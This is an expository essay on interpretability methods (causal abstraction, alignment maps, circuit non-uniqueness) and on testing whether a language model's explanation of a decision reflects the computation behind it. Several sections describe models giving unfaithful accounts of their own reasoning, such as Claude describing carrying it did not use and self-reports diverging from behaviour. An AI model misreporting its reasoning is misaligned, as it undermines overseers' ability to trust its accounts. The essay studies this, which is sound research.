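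Removing a component or a concept is another special case of the framework. The matching algorithm has a variable for whether the researcher has removed the component or concept, and the output depends on this variable. Removal can show that a network uses the expert's opinion, but not whether it combines the opinion with the expert's field, as in c AND t. Even a purely behavioral test is a special case, in which the algorithm has only an input and an output.

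### Coarse and fine algorithms

The hand-built network also implements a finer algorithm, which computes the gaps a and b and then checks whether |a − b| is at most 0.99(a + b). If we treat all gaps above 0 as one value, we get the coarser algorithm with B₁ and B₂. Both algorithms describe the network exactly for whole numbers from 0 to 199, and they don't conflict. Similarly, we can describe a sorting program by each swap it makes or only by the list after each pass.

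Outside that range, the finer algorithm still predicts what the network will do, including its mistake on (0, 200, 0, 1), while the coarser one does not. But the finer algorithm isn't always the better explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar choice between a simple algorithm with an occasional error and a more complicated one without any. They suggest the simpler one may explain more, for instance because it is a better guide to untested inputs.

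*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) distinguished two detailed algorithms that could implement the same coarse one in Llama-3.1-8B. The model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" At a coarse level, it combines a month with a number of months to get another month. It could do this by moving around a circle of twelve months, and it does represent months in a circle when it reads them. Or it could add 6 to August's number, 8, to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

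The researchers used DAS to locate the starting month and the number of months, each with an IIA above 95 percent, just before the feed-forward network in layer 18. Right after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, which suggests that the model had combined the two there. The researchers then copied the result from questions about months into ordinary sums. In over 60 percent of cases, the model output the predicted number, such as 14 for a question whose answer was "February", or that number plus 100. It never output a month. Two questions with the answer "March" could give 3 and 15, but if the model had already worked out the month, a sum should have received the same information from both.

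This is strong evidence for ordinary addition, since 3 and 15 would have the same position on a circle of twelve. Copying from sums into questions about months also worked as predicted, but only about 40 percent of the time for some of the cyclic tasks. Testing only the coarse algorithm could not have distinguished the two methods.

High IIA for a coarse variable doesn't show that the network has already computed that variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found this in a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But they could divide these directions into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The model had stored the two words separately, and a later step could work out the relation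 between them. In the other task, by contrast, IIA was only about 0.5 when they tried to extract an object's identity from the directions for equality.

The same thing could happen with m in our worked example. If a site holds c and t separately, copying the whole site from another run also transfers the correct value of c AND t, so the site passes the test for m. To check, we can copy c alone from a run with c = 1 and t = 0 into a run with c = 0 and t = 1. In both runs, m is 0. If the model then acts as if m were 1, the site holds the two inputs and the model combines them later.

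Specifying the level of description doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because two algorithms at the same level can conflict. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such conflicts from descriptions at different levels, which can all be true. The paper reports that a tiny network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 perfectly matched two algorithms with different intermediate steps, each with an IIA of 1.

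To say whether two computations use the same algorithm, we have to choose how much detail to include when we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks can share an algorithm at the level of the whole network even if their circuits work differently. The same applies to a model's decision and its explanation. Suppose we ask a model which month is six months after August, and it finds February by adding 6 and 8 to get 14. When we ask it to explain, it reaches February again by counting forward from August. Both passes use the same algorithm if we describe only the starting month, the number of months and the result, but not if we also include the sum of 14.

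## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

We also have to choose which translations between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables to allow. If we allow any translation, almost any network matches almost any algorithm. We could then match a model's decision and its explanation to the same algorithm even if they shared no reasoning.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed. The philosopher Oron Shagrir recounts that Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed set of states by fixed rules. In 1992, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor Wordstar.

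Both arguments attack a simple account of implementation, which Curtis-Trudel (2024) sets out in *Computation in Context*. On this account, a system implements a computation if its physical states can be mapped to computational states so that the physical transitions mirror the computational ones. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states in four seconds, and an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we map the rock's first and third states to A and its second and fourth to B, the rock has implemented the automaton's run.

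The mapping works because it only has to cover what the rock did. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails and developed a stricter account. On his view, the system must also make the right transitions from states it was never in. The automaton's state has several components, and each needs its own part of the system. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with the weaker claim that over a limited period every open system still implements the trace of an automaton's run.

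Causal abstraction seems to meet Chalmers's demands. Interchange interventions test what would have happened in other circumstances, and each of the algorithm's variables is matched to its own part of the network. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a 2025 theorem amounts to an even stronger triviality argument, because it holds when these demands are met.

### How a map can contain the algorithm

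Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved the theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It concerns the alignment map, the function that says which parts of a network's activations encode which variable. The map has to be invertible, so that a researcher can change a variable and translate the result back into activations. If the map can be any invertible function of each layer, then some map gives a perfect match between the network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

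- We could list all the possible inputs one by one, as we could with finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
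- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also found no violations among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. The third assumption could fail in models with very large vocabularies, though they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The worked example shows why a map always exists. Suppose a network computes its answer as (c OR s) AND (t OR s), which never involves m, and we want to match it to (c AND t) OR s, which does. We number the eight inputs 1 to 8 in the order of the table that introduced the four routes. The map turns the activations for each input into a code with two coordinates, both equal to the input's number. We call the first coordinate m. We can work out the value of m from it, because it identifies the whole input.

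We take input 7 (c = t = 1, s = 0) as the base and input 3 (c = 0, t = 1, s = 0) as the source, and copy the first coordinate from the source. The code becomes (3, 7). No input produces this code, so we can choose which activation it represents. The algorithm predicts the answer A, since m is now 0 and s is still 0, so we choose an activation that makes the network answer A.

Of the 64 ways to choose a base and a source, 56 produce a mixed code like this one. If we treat all 56 the same way, IIA is 100 percent. The network still doesn't compute m, because we have written the algorithm's answers into the map. The general proof does the same for every layer and for infinitely many inputs, which is possible because each output has infinitely many unused activations that lead to it.

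### Matching networks that cannot do the task

The theorem proves only that a map exists, and it may be impossible to find one by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing power. The simplest relied on individual units, the next were linear, and the most powerful were non-linear, invertible neural networks. The researchers measured IIA on interventions they had not used to train the maps.

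The first task was to compare two pairs of objects. In trained networks with three hidden layers, linear maps found the equality variables easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in all three. A researcher using linear maps would conclude that the network stores these variables in its early layers, but the results from non-linear maps don't support that conclusion. In networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most powerful maps still reached an IIA of over 80 percent.

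The second was the name task, in which a model has to say who received a gift. The algorithm's only intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models could learn the task. But with non-linear maps, IIA was 100 percent in all four models before any training. The untrained models don't meet the theorem's last assumption, so the maps must have supplied much of the computation.

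The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's accuracy. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to reach. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favors linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally.

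Even powerful maps failed to match the network to one algorithm for the equality task, which stores the first object and compares it with the others in a single later step. The theorem guarantees a map for this algorithm too, but IIA stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. The non-linear map exceeded 99 percent on its training data when trained on 1,000 interventions, but stayed at or below 55 percent when trained on 1.28 million, evidently because it couldn't memorize that many cases. In practice, then, a researcher can't match every network to every algorithm, and what they can match depends on the size of the map and the amount of data as well as on the network.

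### Several answers without a powerful map

A different problem remains even if we allow only simple maps. The network that Méloux and colleagues matched to two algorithms had two hidden layers of three units each. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could do this in many ways, such as computing (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), or (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). The researchers listed 56 such algorithms, counting only formulas short enough to fit in the network.

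They then searched for explanations in both directions. Starting from algorithms, they found 159 perfect mappings for the two candidates they tested. Starting from circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or 45,543 in all. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, because they used different intermediate steps or put the same steps in different places.

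When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 in the one that started from circuits. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

This may be partly because XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives interventions little chance to separate the candidates. Consistent with this, networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behavior.

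*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured the problem in pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons. Several different subsets were often sufficient for the same answer when the model's confidence was low, but less often when it was high. Non-uniqueness therefore occurs in language models, but its extent varies from case to case, and the counts from tiny networks are a poor guide to it.

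Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since several explanations can serve equally well. But it matters for the *same algorithm* sense of "the same reasoning". If a decision fits two algorithms and its explanation fits only one of them, we will find that the decision and explanation share an algorithm only if we test that one.

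### Restricting the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. To test this, we need networks whose algorithm we already know. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to use one of two algorithms with the same outputs:

(p AND q) OR (q AND r), or q AND (p OR r),

where p, q and r each say whether two objects are equal. The relation between these formulas is the same as between the two formulas in the worked example. In the networks trained to use the first algorithm, linear maps gave it an IIA of about 1, compared with 0.75 for the second. In those trained to use the second, it scored about 1 and the first scored 0.65. With non-linear maps, these differences almost vanished in the first case and vanished completely in the second.

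This is good evidence that linear maps can identify the right algorithm when non-linear maps can't. But the test was easy for linear maps, because the training procedure had put each variable in its own set of units. The wrong algorithms also scored well above 50 percent, so a researcher who tested only one of them might have concluded that it matched fairly well.

A linear map can also miss a variable that the network represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in a single vector. The direction of each component gives the symbol, and its length gives the position. No linear map can separate the components. They know of no such case in a pretrained language model, so linear maps are a reasonable default there. But failing to find m with a linear map is weak evidence that the model doesn't compute it.

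Linearity also doesn't settle which directions to use. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break each activation into a few active features, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that this breakdown is not unique, so explanations built from the features are underdetermined too.

Another option is to allow any map but penalize complexity. Researchers tried this with probes, where Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorize, but they never agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy. The same problem arises here, because we have no rule for how much extra IIA would justify another layer in the map.

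One partial check is to apply the same map to an untrained copy of the network. The eight-layer map scored about as well on the largest Pythia model before training as after it, so its score was not evidence of what the model had learned. But we can't use this comparison to determine which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

### Testing the match on something new

A map that only stores the right answers should fail on cases it hasn't seen. In the name task, Sutter and colleagues had trained and tested the map on different sentences, but the same names could appear in both. When they tested it on names that weren't in the training sentences, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model, even with complex maps. They could still match it to the trained model, perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one.

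This is the most convincing answer to the results on untrained networks. However, the experiment involved only one algorithm, so it doesn't show that testing on new names would expose a wrong algorithm in a trained network. It may not, because in the networks trained on known algorithms, non-linear maps matched the wrong algorithm even on interventions they weren't trained on. Presumably p, q and r were easy to read from those networks, so the map could learn a general rule for combining them in the wrong way. The map therefore still needs to be restricted, even when it is tested on new cases.

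Geiger, Harding and Icard give generalization a larger role. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense under any invertible translation, however strange, because we can use the translation to control the network. But they argue that such an implementation may explain little. In one of their examples, a system computes whether the first pair of objects is equal (d₁) and separately computes the final answer (d₂). It never checks whether the second pair is equal, but we can recover that result because the second pair is equal exactly when d₁ and d₂ agree. The system therefore implements the usual algorithm after a change of variables, but many people would deny that it really uses that algorithm.

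On their account, such cases lack predictive value. If a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we explain this by saying that she judges each pair and then compares the judgments, we should expect her to succeed with arrows too. A translation that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no basis for such predictions. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how language models handle altered tasks, for example when a price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

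They also discuss three conditions for saying that a state represents something: it carries the information, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The third is especially useful for judging explanations. In the construction with numbered inputs, the value of m comes from the input's number, so it is always what the rule requires. Such a map could never show that a model had misjudged the expert's field on one occasion, which is the kind of error an explanation should reflect.

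Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that these demands make the answer depend on what we want to predict. Curtis-Trudel similarly argues that even if every physical system implements every computation under some description, the claim that a system implements a particular computation is far from trivial once the context has fixed how to describe the system.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models share an interpretation without naming an algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. This approach could help us compare a decision with an explanation, where we care more about whether the algorithms match than about what they are. But their conditions for equivalence rely on how similar the models' representations are, so we would still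 have to choose how to compare activations.

### Matching an explanation to a decision it never used

Suppose the evidence never favors B in a set of test prompts, so s is always 0, and the model explains itself by route 4, which reads only the answer. Its report then equals m on every prompt. In a real network, the explanation pass can attend to the prompt, so its activations can still contain the expert's opinion and field even if these have no effect on the report. An unrestricted map could therefore match the explanation pass to an algorithm that computes c AND t and reports the result. A second map could match the decision pass to the same algorithm. Both maps would have perfect IIA, although the explanation pass never computes c AND t.

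To guard against this, researchers need to choose the class of maps before they see the results and use the same class for both passes. They also need to test the match on interventions that weren't used to fit it. In the construction with eight inputs, suppose we fit the map on 40 of the 56 mixed codes. Nothing then determines which activations the other 16 stand for, so the map's answers for those codes can only be guesses. With real prompts, researchers could fit the map on some experts and fields and test it on others. They should also include prompts where the evidence alone favors B, since route 4 wrongly reports following the expert on those prompts.

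Several algorithms can fit the same network, so the test must also compare c AND t with rival algorithms. Two obvious rivals for the explanation pass are reporting whether the answer is B (route 4) and reporting whether the prompt quotes an expert in favor of B (route 3). If c AND t fits the held-out interventions no better than these do, the match is not evidence that the explanation uses the decision's algorithm. If it fits clearly better, researchers can reject these two rivals, but an algorithm they didn't test might fit just as well.

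## Can two computations share an algorithm but no components?

Two separate networks can implement the same algorithm without sharing any components. A model's decision and its explanation may do the same if they run on different parts of one network. The claim that an explanation "has the same algorithm" as a decision can mean two things. On the *content* reading, the text of the explanation describes an algorithm that the decision pass implements. On the *process* reading, the decision pass and the explanation pass implement the same algorithm, regardless of what the text describes. The two passes can't share a whole algorithm, because one produces a letter and the other a sentence, but they can share the part that leads from the inputs to the reason. In the worked example, that part is the rule m = c AND t.

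Either reading can be true without the other. Suppose the artificial model has learned to add "I choose B if a relevant expert or the evidence favors it" to every answer. The sentence describes the model's rule correctly, but the explanation pass repeats it without working out c AND t for the current case. Suppose instead that the explanation pass works out c AND t, but the model has learned to write "I relied on the evidence" whenever the result is 1. The two passes then share the rule, but the text describes it incorrectly.

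### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and compared its account of its arithmetic with how it did the arithmetic. They built an approximate copy of the model from features with recognizable meanings, then traced which features contributed to a given output.

For 36 + 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how the model computed 95 in this conversation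 and found the same features, so being asked in words had not made it switch to the carrying method.

The explanation is right about the last digit, since both methods get it from 6 and 9. It is wrong about the tens digit, which the model got from an estimate rather than by carrying a 1. On the content reading, how badly the explanation fails therefore depends on how much detail we require.

An intervention could test for carrying directly. The researchers ran a related test on a journal citation, where the model had to add a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms the last-digit path, but the school method predicts the same result because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. A more informative test would replace "6 plus 9" with "2 plus 3" while the model adds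 36 and 59. The last digit would still be 5, but a model that carried would have no 1 to carry and would answer 85. A model that relied on the estimate would still answer 95.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, where the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations but learned to add by a different process. This is plausible, but they traced how the model produced the answer, not how it produced the explanation. Their result counts against the content reading but leaves the process reading open. When the model wrote "6+9=15", it may have reused the same last-digit features or reproduced a familiar pattern.

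The same paper includes a case where the model's explanation named a real cause of its answer. The model read about a pregnant patient with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and chose visual disturbances as the next symptom to ask about. It then gave preeclampsia, which the prompt had not mentioned, as the reason. Features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of another illness it had represented. These are selected examples, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

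### Explanations that name a missing step

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) tested the content reading on thousands of answers to questions that combine two facts, such as "What is the home country of the director of the film *Persona*?" The answer is Sweden, and the bridge between the facts is Ingmar Bergman. The model answered first and then explained its answer, and a second model extracted the bridge given in the explanation.

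To test whether the decision pass had represented that bridge, the researchers took activations at the last token of the first name in the question ("Persona"). They inserted each into a separate prompt asking "What is the following?" and let the model describe it. They call an explanation faithful if the bridge it names appears in at least one of these descriptions. The table gives results for correct answers, in percent.

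| Model | Explanation names the correct bridge | Correct bridge found in activations | Bridge in the explanation found in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.0 | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.0 | 58.5 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 77.8 | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 52.9 | 51.1 |

The difference between the first two columns implies that at least 10 to 17 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, named a correct bridge that the researchers had not found in the activations. Some of these may be correct confabulations. A model could associate *Persona* directly with Sweden and work out the director only when someone asks for a reason. Bhan and colleagues also suggest that models often bypass the bridge. But the method covers only one token and a limited range of layers, so it may have missed some bridges that the models used.

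Finding a bridge doesn't show that the model used it, either. Lindsey and colleagues ran a stronger test on a similar question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Bhan and colleagues did intervene on models as they sorted news articles and legal clauses into categories and explained each choice. For each concept in an explanation, such as "financial markets", they removed increasing amounts of its direction from the activations and measured how the probability of the chosen category changed. When the category was correct, the average share of named concepts that affected this probability ranged from 55 to 96 percent for news and from 53 to 95 percent for legal clauses. Larger models did not consistently score higher. On news, Gemma-2-9B reached 96 percent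 and Gemma-2-27B reached 74 percent.

This is better evidence, but it shows which factors affect a decision, not how the model combines them. In the worked example, removing either c or t can change the answer. An explanation that named both would receive a full score even if it wrongly said that the model follows anyone who is either an expert *or* in the relevant field.

### The same rule on different components

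To test the process reading, we vary the inputs and ignore the wording. Suppose c = t = 1 and s = 0, so that all four routes report following the expert. If t changes to 0, routes 1 and 2 stop reporting this, but route 3 continues because its report doesn't depend on t. Route 3 therefore can't be using the rule c AND t. Route 4 fails the test when c and t are both 0, because changing s from 0 to 1 changes its report even though the rule's inputs stay the same.

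In a network built by hand, two computations can share an algorithm but no components. Route 2 with a separate copy, for example, follows the rule exactly but shares no components with the decision.

Route 1 is a less obvious case. The component that computes c AND t runs once, before the answer, and the explanation pass only copies the result. The explanation pass therefore implements the rule only if we count the earlier steps as part of the computation behind the explanation. That seems reasonable, since the explanation depends on them, but it means that route 1 satisfies the process reading by sharing a state, while route 2 does so by repeating the steps.

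### Testing a frozen map

The alignment map between activations and variables offers a way to test the process reading in a real network. The idea is to fit the map on the decision pass alone, freeze it and then try it on the explanation pass:

1. Use distributed alignment search to find directions R that encode m in the decision pass, and check on new prompts that c AND t fits better than rival rules.
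2. Ask for an explanation, with the answer held fixed in the transcript.
3. At a position in the explanation pass, replace the part of the activation along R with its value from another run.
4. Count how often the report becomes the one that c AND t gives for the other run.

A good score would be hard to put down to a flexible map, because nothing about the explanation went into fitting it.

A poor score would not refute the process reading, because a separate copy of the rule may store its result along different directions. The researcher therefore also needs to fit a new map of the same class on the explanation pass and test it on new prompts.

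The table shows the scores we would expect from the artificial model if all eight inputs are equally likely. For the first column, we apply the frozen map where the decision pass formed m, to test whether the report reads that state. For the second, we apply it at the same layer in the explanation pass. A later position can read the earlier m only from the next layer onward, so the map can pick up m at this layer only if the model has computed it again.

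| How the model reports | Frozen map, decision pass | Frozen map, explanation pass | New map, explanation pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1: reads m | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Route 2: recomputes m′ with the same weights | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Route 2: recomputes m′ with a separate copy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Route 3: reads c | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Route 4: reads the answer | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The three columns together separate all five cases. But a swap that has no effect scores 0.63 for routes 1 and 2, because m often has the same value in both runs. A better test would use only pairs of runs in which m differs, so that such a swap would score 0 for these routes.

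Nobody appears to have published this test on explanations, so the table is a derivation rather than a finding. The closest precedent for the method is *Interpretability at Scale*, which asked the Alpaca model to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds. The best-fitting algorithm checked whether the price was above the lower bound and whether it was below the upper one, then combined the results with AND. Its interchange intervention accuracy at the best sites was at or above 0.85, the model's own accuracy on the task. Two rival algorithms peaked at about 0.72, compared with the roughly 0.60 they would have scored with a random map. The match also held when the inputs and instructions changed. But in all these cases the model was judging prices, not explaining its judgments.

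Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions from the choices that four models made in two gambling games, one about turning over cards and one about inflating a balloon. They added these directions to the activations while the models played or gave self-reports on personality questionnaires. They measured each effect in units of the spread that random directions produced, and counted it only if it exceeded 3.5 units.

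The directions built from choices shifted the models' play by a median of 42.1 units and their self-reports by only 1.8. Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests on self-reports and in none of 40 on play. Combining the two kinds of direction could make a model describe itself as cautious while it played more boldly.

This is a reason not to assume that whatever drives a model's choices also drives what it reports about them. However, a direction built from one game kept only 7 percent of its effect in the other. It may have encoded something like "turn over more cards" rather than a general attitude to risk, and if so, there was little reason to expect it to affect a questionnaire. The reports also concerned a general disposition, not why the model had made a particular choice.

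### Comparing algorithms without naming them

A frozen map requires a candidate algorithm. Sun and Toneva developed a score called congruity that doesn't. For each of two models, they generate other versions that should use the same algorithm, for example by altering components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own sibling or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear function can predict one set of activations from the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each model is closer to its own sibling, then

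congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the algorithms are the same, siblings should be no closer than strangers, so both probabilities are 0.5 and congruity is 1. If siblings are always closer than strangers, both probabilities are 1 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. They produced 100 networks for each algorithm, with two to six layers and widely varying sizes. All were at least 96 percent accurate.

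Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score also reflects partial similarity. This is useful because whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the level of detail. The method also worked on GPT-2 and Pythia language models, which earlier research had studied on the task of naming who receives a gift. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. According to that research, the larger Pythia models use more components for the task than the smaller ones but follow the same algorithm.

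Comparing a decision with its explanation is harder, because they are two tasks in one model. Sun and Toneva compared two tasks in GPT-2, predicting the next word of ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence, which depend heavily on grammar. Two tasks may score this high just because they use the same network, so a comparison of decisions and explanations would need a baseline, such as explanations of unrelated decisions.

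Their theory also doesn't cover this case well. It assumes that both models do the same task and give similar outputs. If d is the distance between the two models' representations, they prove that the distance between the algorithms is at least

(d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1),

where Δ limits how far the outputs may differ, δ₁ and δ₂ measure how imperfectly the representations capture the outputs, and L measures how sensitive the representations are to changes in the circuit. A letter and a paragraph differ so much that Δ could easily exceed d. The bound would then be negative and tell us nothing. Reducing the explanation to a yes-or-no report on the expert would help.

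The score is also misleading when one set of versions varies much more than the other. Suppose one set forms a tight cluster in the middle of a widely scattered one. Members of the cluster are always closest to each other, so p₁ is 1. Scattered members may be closer to the cluster than to other members of their own set, so p₂ may be near 0. Congruity is then close to 1 even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. This could well happen with decisions and explanations, so researchers should report both p₁ and p₂.

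### How much has to match

Computer scientists don't have an agreed definition of "the same algorithm", even for ordinary programs. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no precise definition could capture what people mean by the phrase. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 12 and 30, one version divides 30 by 12 and keeps the remainder, 6. Another subtracts 12 from 30 twice and also reaches 6. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm, and the difference disappears on a simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction. Blass and colleagues also connect quite different algorithms by a series of changes so small that no single one seems to create a new algorithm.

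*When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no definition. The distance depends on chains of transformations that turn one program into another without changing what it computes. Like congruity, the distance allows two algorithms to be more or less alike.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a stricter standard in *Computation and Cognition* (1984) for judging when a computer program explains human thinking rather than merely reproducing its results. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, described in terms of the underlying system's basic operations. Division and repeated subtraction are therefore different algorithms if the system can find a remainder in one basic step. One sign of strong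 equivalence is that the program needs more steps for the problems that take people longer.

We don't know what to count as a basic operation in a transformer, since a single layer can do what we would describe as several steps. But the decision and the explanation run on the same network, so they have the same operations available. Effort is less useful as a sign of a shared algorithm, because a transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, but errors may be better evidence. A model that adds by carrying and forgets the 1 will always be ten too low, while a model that combines a last digit with a bad estimate can be ten too low or ten too high. If Claude's mistakes went in both directions, that would be evidence against its claim that it carries the 1, even without access to its activations.

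### Does a correct recomputation count?

Route 2 with a separate copy meets the process reading as fully as possible, but it uses nothing from the decision's own computation. The best argument for calling this the same reasoning is that it generalizes as the decision does. If the expert's field changes, the answer and the explanation change together. Recomputation can even reveal a faulty rule. If the model treats a famous surgeon as an authority on every branch of medicine, and the explanation pass applies the same rule, it will report following the surgeon on questions about skin disease, and a user can see the problem. We also accept recomputation from people. An accountant who has lost her worksheet can justify the total by adding up the entries again.

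The argument against this is that an explanation of a decision is about a particular event, while a recomputation only shows what the rule implies for the input. If the decision pass gets the expert's field wrong and answers B for that reason, route 2 may get it right and so leave out the mistake a user would most want to know about.

High average accuracy can hide this. Suppose the decision pass gets m wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the recomputation makes independent mistakes at the same rate. Route 2 then agrees with the m behind the decision in 90.5 percent of all cases, but in only 5 percent of the cases where the decision pass got m wrong.

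The independence assumption probably understates how often a recomputation that uses the same weights would repeat the decision's errors. A transformer's mistakes are not random, since the same text produces the same activations apart from rounding. If a phrase in the prompt misled the model about the expert's field during the decision pass, it may mislead the model again during the explanation pass. A separate copy is less likely to repeat the error. But the explanation pass also has the answer and the user's question in its context, and it can compute over many tokens, so it may get right what the decision pass got wrong.

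A correct recomputation is good enough to count as the same reasoning for predicting what a model will do, but not for finding out why it made a particular mistake, unless the recomputation repeats the mistake. To measure how often that happens, researchers could use a map fitted on the decision pass to collect prompts where the model misjudged the expert, then check whether its explanations follow the mistaken value or the correct one. When an explanation follows the mistaken value, the model either read that value or made the same mistake again. Researchers could tell which by swapping m in the decision pass.

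## Does reasoning written before the answer settle the question?

In all the cases so far, the model answers first and explains afterwards. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce long ones. The order matters because text written before the answer is input to every later run of the network. If a model writes "the expert is a specialist, so B is likely" and then answers B, that sentence may have helped cause the answer, which would make it part of the decision.

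But text that comes before an answer doesn't have to cause it, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model may have settled on its answer while processing the question, then written an argument that had no effect on that answer.

### Two paths from a hint to an answer

Suppose a prompt includes the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The hint can change the reasoning the model writes, which can then change the answer. The hint can also affect the answer directly, because the model can still attend to the prompt when it answers. To separate these two effects, we combine a prompt from one run with the written reasoning from another.

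Let x be the prompt without the hint and x_h the prompt with it. Let w and w_h be the texts the model writes in response to each, and p(x, w) the probability it then gives to B. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use these definitions, averaged over many questions:

- natural direct effect: NDE = p(x_h, w) − p(x, w);
- natural indirect effect: NIE = p(x, w_h) − p(x, w).

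Here is an invented example, with the probability of B in each combination.

| | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The hint raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.90, a total effect of 0.80. The direct effect is 0.20, and the indirect effect, which runs through the text, is 0.40. The other 0.20 appears only when the hint and the altered text occur together. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which here gives 0.60. The share of the effect attributed to the text is therefore 50% or 75%, depending on the definition.

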